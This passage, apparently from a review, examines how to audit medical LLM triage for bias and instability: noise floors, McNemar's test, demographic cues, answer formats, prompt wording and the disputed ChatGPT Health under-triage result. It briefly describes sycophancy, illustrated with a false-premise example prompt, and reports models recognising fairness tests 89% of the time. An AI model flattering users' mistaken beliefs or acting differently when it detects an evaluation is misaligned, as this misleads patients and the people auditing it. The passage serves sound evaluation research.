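Suppose a model recommends emergency care in 30% of runs when the note describes a woman and in 40% when it describes a man. The noise floors are 42% and 48%, with an average of 45%. The expected flip rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%. The model recommends emergency care for ten more men than women per hundred patients of each sex, but this difference raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average noise floor.

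Measuring the floor for only one version makes the problem worse. The flip rate of 46% is four percentage points above the woman's floor and two below the man's, so an auditor who measured only the man's floor would find fewer flips than noise alone seems to produce. A flip rate near or below the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

Flip rates are more informative when the model is nearly certain about one version. Suppose it never recommends emergency care for the woman but does so for the man in 10% of runs. The flip rate is then 10%, and the woman's floor, the rate at which repeated runs of her version disagree, is zero. The formula still holds, because the man's floor is 18% and the average of the two floors is 9%. The difference between the floors is also evidence of an effect, since the floor of a yes-or-no decision can't change unless the probability of a yes does. Equal floors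 don't rule out an effect, because probabilities of 40% and 60% both give a floor of 48%.

### Testing the direction of the difference

The flip rate also doesn't show which version fared worse. In 100 pairs from the model above, we would expect only the man to get emergency care in 28, only the woman in 18, and both to get the same decision in the other 54. McNemar's test uses only the 46 pairs with different decisions and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the man and the woman were equally likely to be the one who gets emergency care. That probability is about 18%, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. With 400 pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 112 to 72, and the probability would be only about 0.4%.

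An audit needs far fewer pairs if it uses the direction of the flips. To have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point effect at the usual 5% threshold, an auditor would need roughly 400 pairs with McNemar's test. Comparing the flip rate with the average floor would require nearly 20,000 pairs, even if the floor were known exactly. McNemar's test also needs only one run of each version and no estimate of the floor, provided that every pair comes from a different case. Even a hundred runs of one case would provide almost no information about other cases.

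McNemar's test fails when effects in opposite directions cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits using the noise they had measured in a Claude model, shifting the probability of a decision by ten percentage points in every case. When all the shifts went in the same direction, the test detected them in 15% of audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. When half the cases shifted up and half down, it found a difference in only 5% of audits with 300 cases, no more than its allowed false-alarm rate.

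A model that under-triaged women with chest pain and men with depression could therefore pass an audit. Auditors can catch this only by testing different kinds of case separately, or by running both versions of each case often enough to estimate the shift in that case.

### Measured noise floors

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floors of six models by running each of their 16 cases repeatedly with the same patient description. In each run, the model triaged the patient, ordered tests, received fixed results, reconsidered, prescribed and wrote up the case. They ran five models ten times per case and Claude Sonnet six times. The table gives the percentage of pairs of runs with identical inputs that differed.

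| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate to intensive care | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Refer to another service | 7.5 | 3.7 | 33.1 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| Triage as level 1 or 2 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 43.9 | 26.5 | 0 | 31.0 |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 31.2 |
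| Advise caution with a controlled drug | 17.9 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
| All six decisions | 8.7 | 6.7 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 23.7 |

Llama 3.1's answers on whether a patient belonged in the two most urgent triage levels were inconsistent almost as often as coin tosses would be. Qwen3 had the lowest overall floor, or baseline flip rate, and Phi-3 had the highest, although they are the two smallest models whose size is public. Auditors therefore need to measure the floor separately for each model and each decision, even when models are similar in size. In Claude Haiku, for example, a flip rate of 10% would be four times the floor for opioids but well below the floor for controlled-drug caution.

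The controlled-drug figure may partly reflect a vague question, because the prompt gave no criteria for caution. The researchers also couldn't set or record the temperature of the two Claude models and ran the others at default settings, so some differences between columns may come from settings rather than the models.

With only 16 cases, the figures for single decisions are rough. The 95% interval for Claude Haiku's admission decisions runs from 5% to 24%. In an earlier attempt with four cases, that model's overall floor was 13.6%, compared with 8.7% with 16, and two of the six decisions appeared never to change. Most of the instability came from a few cases. Of Claude Haiku's 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same result in all ten runs.

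### Why temperature 0 does not always remove the noise

Repeated runs at temperature 0 should be identical, because the model doesn't sample its words at random. On the researchers' own computer, the noise disappeared at this setting for Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 and fell from 23.8% to 2.7% for Phi-3. For gpt-oss-20b, which they ran through the hosting company Groq, the noise fell from 10.0% at temperature 1 to 2.4% at temperature 0.

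Bellibatlu and colleagues explain that temperature controls the choice between tokens but not the calculation of their scores. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A hosting company processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this small difference can change which ranks first, and every later token depends on that choice. Engineers have built software that avoids the problem, but it runs more slowly.

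Auditors have to measure the noise floor even at temperature 0, by checking how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews attributed flip rates below 5% to chance for all five models, but they had measured the noise floor for only one, where it was 0.4%.

Auditing at temperature 0 is also the wrong choice if the hospital will use a higher temperature. The same shift in log-odds can have very different effects at the two settings, as the earlier example showed.

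### Labels, names and dialect

Researchers can signal that a patient is Black by stating it, by using a first name, or by writing the patient's message in African American English. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cues lead to the same conclusion. They also tested a fourth cue, an earlier conversation by a real user from the same group. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for health, salary or legal advice. A typical health prompt described a symptom and asked whether the user should see a doctor, yes or no.

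The cue often affected the answers more than the user's group did. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue shifted the answers across prompts. The shifts for Black and white users with the same cue had an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same group with different cues. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can pass that test, so the reversals may be small. But 32% of the time, an audit using only one cue would have found a racial difference in a different direction from the one most cues showed.

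The models often failed to recognise the cues. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users labelled as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with names common among Black Americans, depending on the list of names. For Llama, the range for names was 5% to 11%. If a study finds that names make no difference, it may only be because the model didn't connect them with a race.

A model can respond to a cue without recognising the group it signals. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models'. The dialect prompts also had simpler sentences and vocabulary, and Tonneau and colleagues found that reading level predicted the answers for every model and task, so the cause may be the writing style rather than anything the model associates with race. A patient who writes that way gets the same advice whichever the cause, but a developer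 would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

Explicit labels may make models look fairer than they are, since developers train models to be careful with such labels. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models everyday moral dilemmas and either stated each person's race and gender or had the model infer them from a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, decisions turned against the person 4.4 percentage points more often than with labels, and in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The result held when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles. However, three of the models, including GPT-4o, moved the other way. A logic puzzle is also an odd substitute for the hints about race and gender in a medical record.

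### Ratings, rankings and list position

Audits may also produce different results because they use different question formats. In a study of charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave five current models applications or cases that differed only in the person's name and asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four people. The reversal didn't appear in any of the three fields.

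When asked to rank four cases that were identical apart from the names, every model ranked them equal every time, as the instructions allowed. The models did the same when the cases differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Such a test can't reveal a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran varied the quality of the cases and rotated the names among them. This also disguised the purpose of the test. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time with identical cases and 2% of the time with mixed ones.

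The second problem is position. People listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking. That is about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the rankings, but the uncertainty is too great to say that position matters more, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), an audit outside medicine, swapping the order of the answer options changed 38% to 73% of decisions in some models, while repeating the test changed at most about 4%. Auditors who don't balance the order can easily mistake such an effect for bias.

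### Few names, few cases and many comparisons

An audit that uses one name for each group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, one model rated pain slightly lower for white men than for every other identity. Nearly all of this gap came from one of the two white male names. Ratings for the other identities were on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's and 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

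A comparison can also mislead when different names are attached to different cases. In a side test of reworded instructions, Vohra and Ravikiran found that one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But their schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which the models had already rated lower under the original wording. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. They reported the error in full.

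A study with too few cases cannot reach statistical significance, however biased the model is. With four cases and one pair from each, the most lopsided outcome is four differences in the same direction. Chance alone would produce that 12.5% of the time, counting either direction, so no result could reach the 5% threshold. More runs per case would measure the model's behavior on those four cases more precisely but wouldn't show whether the bias extends to others.

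Large audits risk false alarms because they test many groups, models and decisions at once. If there were no real differences, 36 independent tests at the 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time. Researchers therefore apply stricter thresholds. The Holm correction limits the chance of any false alarm, while the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results.

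Vohra and Ravikiran applied the second correction method to 36 planned comparisons, and none remained significant. Without it, they could have reported that models rate Black job applicants 0.047 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. But correction also makes a small real effect harder to detect as an audit includes more comparisons.

### No detected difference and demonstrated equivalence

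An audit may find no significant difference only because it was too small to detect one. To show that two groups receive practically the same treatment, researchers use an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare the groups equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

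Suppose a hospital decides to tolerate a difference of up to 2 percentage points in under-triage between women and men. An audit finds a difference of 1 point, with a confidence interval from −3 to +5. This result is inconclusive. The difference isn't significant, because the interval includes zero, but the true difference could be as large as 5 points, so the audit hasn't shown that it is tolerable. If the interval were 0.5 to 1.5, the difference would be significant but small enough to tolerate.

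Vohra and Ravikiran's triage results include a strong null result and a weak one for the same models and patients. In the ratings, the difference between Black and white patients was 0.003 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.021, well within their margin of 0.090. In the rankings, the margin was 0.067 places, but they could reliably detect only differences of 0.23 places or more, so they could neither find nor rule out an effect of the size Lukk had reported.

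The researchers also checked their method by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method recovered 0.48 places of an added 0.50, but couldn't distinguish an added 0.10 from zero. This kind of check takes little effort, and readers learn much more about a null result from it than from the lack of significance.

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that statistics can't provide. Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on the size of Lukk's findings, which made sense for testing whether those findings generalise, but a hospital can't use it to judge whether 0.09 of a rating point matters to a patient. Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the results, since anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

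### Invariance, parity and calibration

Every method above tests whether swapping a detail changes the decision (counterfactual invariance). The group measures from the first section instead compare results between groups of patients. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews measured parity by comparing the shares of women and men whom the model put in level 1 or 2. For calibration, they compared how often the hospital later admitted women and men at the same triage level, and used the level with the largest gap.

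A model can do well on one fairness measure and badly on another. When swapping the patient's sex changed DeepSeek-V3.1's answer, the woman received the less urgent level about twice as often as the man. Yet the model's parity gap was 2.4 percentage points and its calibration gap 1.3, both within the limits the researchers had set in advance. One reason is that the parity gap counts only changes between levels 2 and 3, so moving a woman from level 3 to level 4 doesn't affect it.

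Calibration also depends on the outcome that researchers choose. If the outcome is hospital admission, and doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, a model that underrates women's illness by the same amount will look well calibrated.

A perfectly invariant model can still fail the group tests. The cause may be harmless, such as more of the men in the sample having heart attacks, or it may be a blind spot like model C's in the first section. Researchers need to know which patients were actually ill to tell these causes apart.

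## Question wording, instructions and answer format

Many choices in writing a prompt can change a model's answer even though they have nothing to do with the patient's condition. A developer decides whether the model should reply with a letter or a paragraph, whether to show it solved cases first, and whether to ask for its reasoning. A patient may write "puffer" where a doctor would write "inhaler". The choice between a letter and a paragraph is central to a dispute over a widely reported test of ChatGPT Health.

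### Rewording the question

Researchers testing sensitivity to wording need rewordings that keep the meaning, and software is bad at producing them. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) replaced medical terms in exam questions with the nearest synonym by similarity score. One replacement was "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the chest). That swap changes the meaning, so a model that changes its answer in response isn't necessarily unstable. The study found that models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 mostly tolerated swapped words but often failed when sentences were rearranged. It is hard to know how many of the failures came from altered meaning.

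Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, checked their rewrites much more strictly. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in ten ways. Three smaller models then checked whether each rewrite and its original implied each other, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that failed two of the three checks. Two language models and a clinician reviewed the rest. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,761 remained.

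The researchers gave these questions to 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They read each model's choice from the probabilities of the answer letters, without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Depending on the model and the question set, 7% to 17% of rewrites changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of questions, the model was right under some wordings and wrong under others.

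Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones caused the most changes, while spelling out abbreviations or switching between active and passive sentences caused few. Patients' everyday wording is therefore a bigger problem for these models than nurses' shorthand. Extra medical training didn't consistently help, and the models' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they were right. On one question set, Qwen 2.5 3B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 90% but was right 40% of the time.

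The researchers ran the models in a compressed form that needs less memory, as a clinic with cheap hardware might. Compression made some models less stable. On one question set, rewording changed 7% of answers from the compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and 3% from the uncompressed version.

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) put 600 questions to five small models in five styles, including formal, simplified and bare. A hospital that tested only for consistency would have picked Gemma 2, which was the most consistent model but among the least accurate. On 77 of 200 questions from the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles.

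### The order of facts and options

There is less evidence about the effect of the order of the clinical facts. Alkaeed and colleagues cite Hager and colleagues' study of 2,400 hospital cases, in which the performance of Llama 2 models varied by 5% to 18% depending on the order of the information. These models are now very old.

Hospital software often has to shorten long records, which can make a model less accurate. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 1,000 research questions, each with the abstract that answers it. The 4-billion-parameter version got 45.8% right with the full abstract and 34.5% with none. Its accuracy was 44.5% when half the abstract was removed from one end, but 13.8% when half was removed from the other, far worse than with no abstract.

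Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model needs the opening, and they advise developers to cut from the end. But in their methods section, they define the harmless cut as keeping the final half. That definition fits their other results better, since the model scored 41.9% with only the conclusions and 28.9% with only the background. The large effect may well be real, but developers should test the advice before following it.

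The same researchers rearranged the answer options in 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. On average, the 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer 59.1% of the time. Moving every option along by one or two places lowered its accuracy by up to 27.4 percentage points, from 47.6%. That would leave the model below the 25% expected from guessing.

These figures are hard to reconcile with another of the researchers' experiments, in which the same model answered 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders. Its accuracy averaged 45.1% across the orders, and its answers agreed 70% of the time. Taking a majority vote across the orders raised accuracy to 49.0%. Option order clearly affects MedGemma's answers, but probably less than one would conclude from the 59.1% figure.

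Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested three small open models with every assignment of letters to four triage levels. The models' choices mostly followed the level rather than the letter, with the same level chosen 64% to 83% of the time. Even so, Gemma 3 4B got 55.0% of cases right with the standard lettering and an average of 69.8% with the others. With the standard lettering, it repeatedly chose "see a doctor in a few weeks" for patients who needed one within two days. Alkaeed cites a drop of only 2% to 3% in GPT-4's accuracy when the options were reordered.

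### Worked examples, roles and step-by-step reasoning

Developers often put a few solved questions in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting, or ask the model to reason step by step. Either method can make answers worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared these methods on the entrance-exam questions, again with the smaller MedGemma.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only, direct answer | 47.6% |
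| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 41.9% |
| Three worked examples | 35.7% |
| Three worked examples and step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered scores by 5.7 points on its own but raised them by 5.1 points when the prompt already contained worked examples. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for only half of this table.

The researchers suggest that the examples taught the model to favour certain letters. They report that its position bias, a measure of how far its choice of letters departs from the distribution of correct answers, rose from 0.14 to 0.47. But by their formula, a model that gets 35.7% of questions right can't score above 0.32, so although the bias may have increased, it can't have increased by the amount they report.

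Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy overall because it turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and only 512 wrong answers into correct ones. In one case, the model's output correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but its final answer was neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

Some of the loss may come from how the researchers limited and scored responses. They cut off each response at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, and counted any response without a readable answer as wrong. A model that reasoned at length could therefore run out of room before answering. When they skipped the written response and took the most probable answer letter, accuracy rose to 51.8%, higher than with any of the prompts.

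A short response limit also affects the evidence on role instructions. Hariprasad found that telling a model to answer as a practising physician reduced accuracy for every model and question set, by up to 21.5 points for Phi-3 Mini. But Hariprasad allowed only ten tokens per response, and a model that begins "As a physician, I would consider" has nearly used them up. The result is good evidence against combining a role with a very short limit, but weaker evidence against using roles at all.

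Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested larger models on a task closer to clinical work. They divided each of 36 teaching cases into five stages: listing possible diagnoses, immediate steps, choosing tests, final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage the models saw the correct answers to the earlier stages. The researchers compared a basic prompt with MedPrompt, which combines worked examples, written reasoning and repeated runs with shuffled answer options.

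GPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7% with MedPrompt, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 17.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 13.5. But GPT-4o's score at the first stage fell from 71.1% to 56.0%, and treatment scores also fell for most models. All three models were already nearly perfect at the final diagnosis, so the researchers didn't try to improve it.

Few of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers used about 30% of the cases as examples, which left roughly 25 for testing. Their main score also counts the correct options a model picked but subtracts nothing for wrong ones, so a prompt that encourages a model to order more tests could raise the score without improving its judgement. Because MedPrompt changes several things at once, the study can't show which of them helped with ordering tests or hurt diagnosis. A hospital that finds a good prompt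 for one task should therefore test it again before using it for another.

### The ChatGPT Health triage test

The required answer format received little attention until Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. They tested the service from 9 to 11 January 2026, a few days after its first release and months before it opened more widely in July.

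One study used 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood results. Four details varied across these 60 vignettes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone else had offered an opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each detail had two options, which gave 16 conditions and 960 responses in total. Only the other person's opinion had a significant effect on triage.

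The service had to choose one of four levels:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make an appointment within weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24–48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

Three physicians had set the correct level. For half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels, and the researchers excluded those vignettes from the emergency figure. Only four of the remaining 30 vignettes were emergencies. They came from two scenarios: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin). The researchers tested each of the four in 16 conditions, which gave 64 responses.

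| Emergency vignette | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma, with findings | 16 | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 16 | 5 |
| Total | 64 | 33 (51.6%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Without asthma, the error rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%. A journal referee objected that the 960 responses made the test look larger than it was, because the small changes to each patient had little effect on the answers.

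Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection), and all 128 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. Including these cases would have lowered the main figure for missed emergencies from 51.6% to 17%. Neither figure measures how often the service misses real emergencies, since both depend on which cases the researchers chose to write. But the service did repeatedly choose "24–48 hours" for a patient who had used his inhaler four times without relief and whose blood carbon dioxide was starting to rise. One of its explanations listed the carbon dioxide as an early warning, then added that he could still speak in full sentences.

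The researchers used only one prompt template, which resembled an exam. They instructed the service to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first. The reply had to contain an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter, and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. The researchers ran each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much replies varied when the same prompt was repeated.

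### Two replications with opposite results

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much of the under-triage depended on this format. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they used the most capable models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In their first study, five models triaged 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a physician's direction. Each scenario included messages in a patient's style. The models answered these messages once by giving a letter under exam-style instructions, and once in free text with no instructions. Two of the five, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted all the free-text answers into letters. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam format and 70.1% without it.

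An asthma case produced a much larger difference. The researchers kept the clinical content the same and ran each answer format 25 times. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it every time in both formats. No other restriction in the template, such as the ban on questions, had a comparable effect.

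Forcing models to answer with a letter hurt performance on one description of asthma but, in a very small comparison, helped on another. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 conditions when it answered the original team's symptoms-only asthma case in its original lettered format. When the researchers removed that format and ran the case twice, both scoring models rated GPT-5.2's advice as less urgent than emergency care.

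The second study used the original 60 vignettes, without the added opinions or barriers to care. A language model rewrote each one as a patient might put it. The rewrites were not supposed to add or remove facts. A physician checked them, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Six models then answered in four formats.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
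|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Original format | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text did worse this time. Overall accuracy differed little, but under-triage of the four emergencies tripled between the first row and the third. All the errors in the original format came from the symptoms-only asthma case, where the models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs.

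### Why the directions differ

Natural wording doesn't explain the reversal. Both studies directly compared letters with free text on patient-style messages, and free text scored 6.4 points higher in the first study and 5.7 points lower in the second.

The difference between the cases probably matters most. The first study's patient with ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin, was vomiting and breathing fast, and had fruity-smelling breath. The models recognised this emergency in every run and every format. The original patient was thirsty, urinating a lot and slightly nauseated, which leaves more room for doubt. The first study also changed two things at once by dropping both the letter and a general instruction to act as a health assistant from its free-text version. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say that the first study doesn't support the general claim, made in an earlier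 version of their paper, that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

The lettering of the answers also differed, though they don't list it among their reasons. A meant an emergency in the first study, and D did in the second. Changing the lettering alone shifted Gemma 3 4B's results by about 15 points, so it could have contributed here.

Their remaining reason is the scoring. When a model answers with a letter, the researchers read it. When it answers in prose, someone has to decide which letter the answer matches, and the scale has no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check his glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them.

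That advice is more urgent than C and less absolute than D. The researchers had told the scoring models to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so the models often gave it a C. All the under-triage labels for free text were Cs. When the same models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

The two scoring models also labelled the same replies differently. For the original wording with free-text answers, one counted 1 of 6 replies to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case as emergency advice, and the other counted 5 of 6. Across the 24 replies to the four emergency vignettes, the under-triage rate was 46% using the first scorer's labels and 25% using the second's.

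Scoring can't fully explain the reversal, though, because the first study converted its free text in the same way. I think the effect of scoring depends on the case. A dramatic case produces an unconditional "go now", which is easy to score, while an early or ambiguous one produces conditional advice, and scoring drops the conditions. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models wrote a new response for each format, and a model that has to give one letter may actually recommend more urgent care than it would in prose.

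### What remains of the 51.6%

The free-text rate of 50% is close to the original 51.6%, but the two have different causes. In the original test, ChatGPT Health answered C when "go to the ER now" was also an option. Nobody had to interpret its prose, so the scoring problem can't explain the original result.

The 17% doesn't refute it either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested different models and used only one of the 16 conditions for each vignette. In that condition, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, so the 17% should be compared with a 25% that rests on a single response. When they ran all 16 conditions of the two symptoms-only emergencies in the original format, Claude Opus 4.6 under-triaged 16 of 32 and GPT-5.2 under-triaged none. High rates of under-triage therefore aren't unique to ChatGPT Health, but not all good models have them.

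The two teams also disagree about the right answer for asthma. The three original physicians, whose agreement across all the vignettes was very high, chose D. A physician on the replication team who checked its scoring thought C was defensible for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe. This is one physician's judgment of a small sample, but if C is acceptable, 28 of the 33 errors would no longer count as errors.

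The symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, which the original team made by deleting the blood results from the full version, has a different weakness. A person with known type 1 diabetes can usually measure his own glucose, so telling him to do so is a reasonable reply, but the answer format did not allow it.

Ramaswamy had already addressed some of this in replies to the journal's referees. One referee doubted that real patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the service answer freely. Ramaswamy replied that fixed letters make results reproducible and reduce subjective interpretation. The difficulty of scoring prose answers somewhat supports this. The team added the forced letter to the paper's limitations. Ramaswamy also argued that organised, complete vignettes probably make the service look better than it would with real patients. The replication addresses only part of that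 argument. Using a patient's wording did not worsen the models' performance when they answered with a letter, but the rewrites kept every fact, and real patients leave things out.

Ramaswamy accepted that the small number of emergencies made the rate imprecise but maintained that the failures were unambiguous and dangerous. These replies predate the replication, and the original team doesn't appear to have answered it publicly.

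Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a response to the original paper from a member of OpenAI's health team, who wrote that the company had rerun the test and let the model reply naturally, and that the model asked for more context in more than 80% of the apparently concerning cases. This fits the replication, in which 60% of free-text replies made the advice depend on something the model didn't know and 37% asked the patient a question. A request for more context isn't evidence that the patient would end up in the right place, because he might not reply or might misjudge his own breathing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test in which researchers script the patient's answers in advance and score the model's final advice, which they consider the most important missing experiment.

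### How much carries over from small models

These effects are probably smaller in frontier models than in small ones. MedGemma 4B got fewer than half of the exam questions right, so many of them were probably borderline for it, and fewer are borderline for a stronger model. Switching from letter answers to free text changed triage accuracy by 17 points for Gemma 3 4B and by an average of 6 points for the six frontier models.

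Averages are less reassuring for patients with borderline cases. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25 correct answers out of 25 when the format changed.

The direction of an effect can reverse even between small models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that answering in free text instead of by letter raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 81.7% to 71.7%. A clinic comparing the two models would therefore find the larger one far more accurate with letter answers but no more accurate with free text.

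Frontier models also differ in how they respond to instructions. In the replication, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried a long prompt that asked the model to think like an experienced clinician, separate how serious a condition was from how soon it needed attention, and choose one of four levels. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy rose from 86.7% with the bare request for a letter to 90.0% with the long prompt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. The long prompt was run only once per case, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's 15-point fall is equivalent to nine of the 60 cases.

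The findings on step-by-step reasoning are the hardest to apply to current frontier models, because many of them reason before answering without being asked. With the long prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with extended reasoning on (81.7%) than off (86.7%), a difference of three cases. The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one case. These differences are too small to justify turning off a model's reasoning.

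## Opinions, irrelevant facts and false statements in the prompt

A real prompt rarely contains only symptoms and a question. It may include a husband's theory, a request that assumes something false, or an old report about a knee. Such content can mislead a model in three ways:

- Anchoring, or giving too much weight to a suggestion or first impression: "My husband says it's only indigestion. How soon should I be seen?"
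- Sycophancy, or going along with a user's mistaken belief or request: "Explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol." (They are the same drug.)
- Treating irrelevant or invented facts as evidence: "Chest pressure for two hours, owns a dog, positive Tarrow sign. How urgent is this?" (There is no Tarrow sign.)

Anchoring and sycophancy can produce the same answer. If a patient writes "I think it's indigestion" and the model agrees, it may have given the suggestion too much weight (anchoring), or its training may have rewarded agreement (sycophancy). Attributing the opinion to a friend helps somewhat to distinguish the two, though the patient may share the friend's view.

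Researchers studied errors like anchoring in doctors long before they tested models for them. In 2024, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced BiasMedQA, a set of exam questions that tests medical models for such errors. Its prompts imitate seven biases that had made doctors less accurate in experiments.

### A friend's opinion in the ChatGPT Health test

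In the ChatGPT Health test described above, Ramaswamy and colleagues put a sentence such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" near the top of half the prompts. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without such a sentence (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%).

Shifts became four times as common, and the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette, which gives a higher ratio when some vignettes are much more prone to shifts than others.

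Random variation is unlikely to explain the 13.3%, because only 3.3% of the versions without an opinion shifted, even though they also differed from one another in race, sex and access to care.

The direction of the effect is much less clear. The paper's abstract describes friends and family who minimised symptoms, but according to its methods section the statements could be false reassurance or false alarm. Of the 40 shifts, including the 8 without an opinion, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. One would expect a roughly even split if reassurance lowered the urgency and alarm raised it. The result shows that an opinion can change the recommendation, but not that reassurance has more influence than alarm.

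Most of the shifts were also small. Of the 32 that followed an opinion, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. For a suspected blood clot in the leg, for example, they accepted both the emergency department and an appointment within 48 hours. Switching between these two is inconsistent and matters to the patient, but neither answer is an error by the study's standard.

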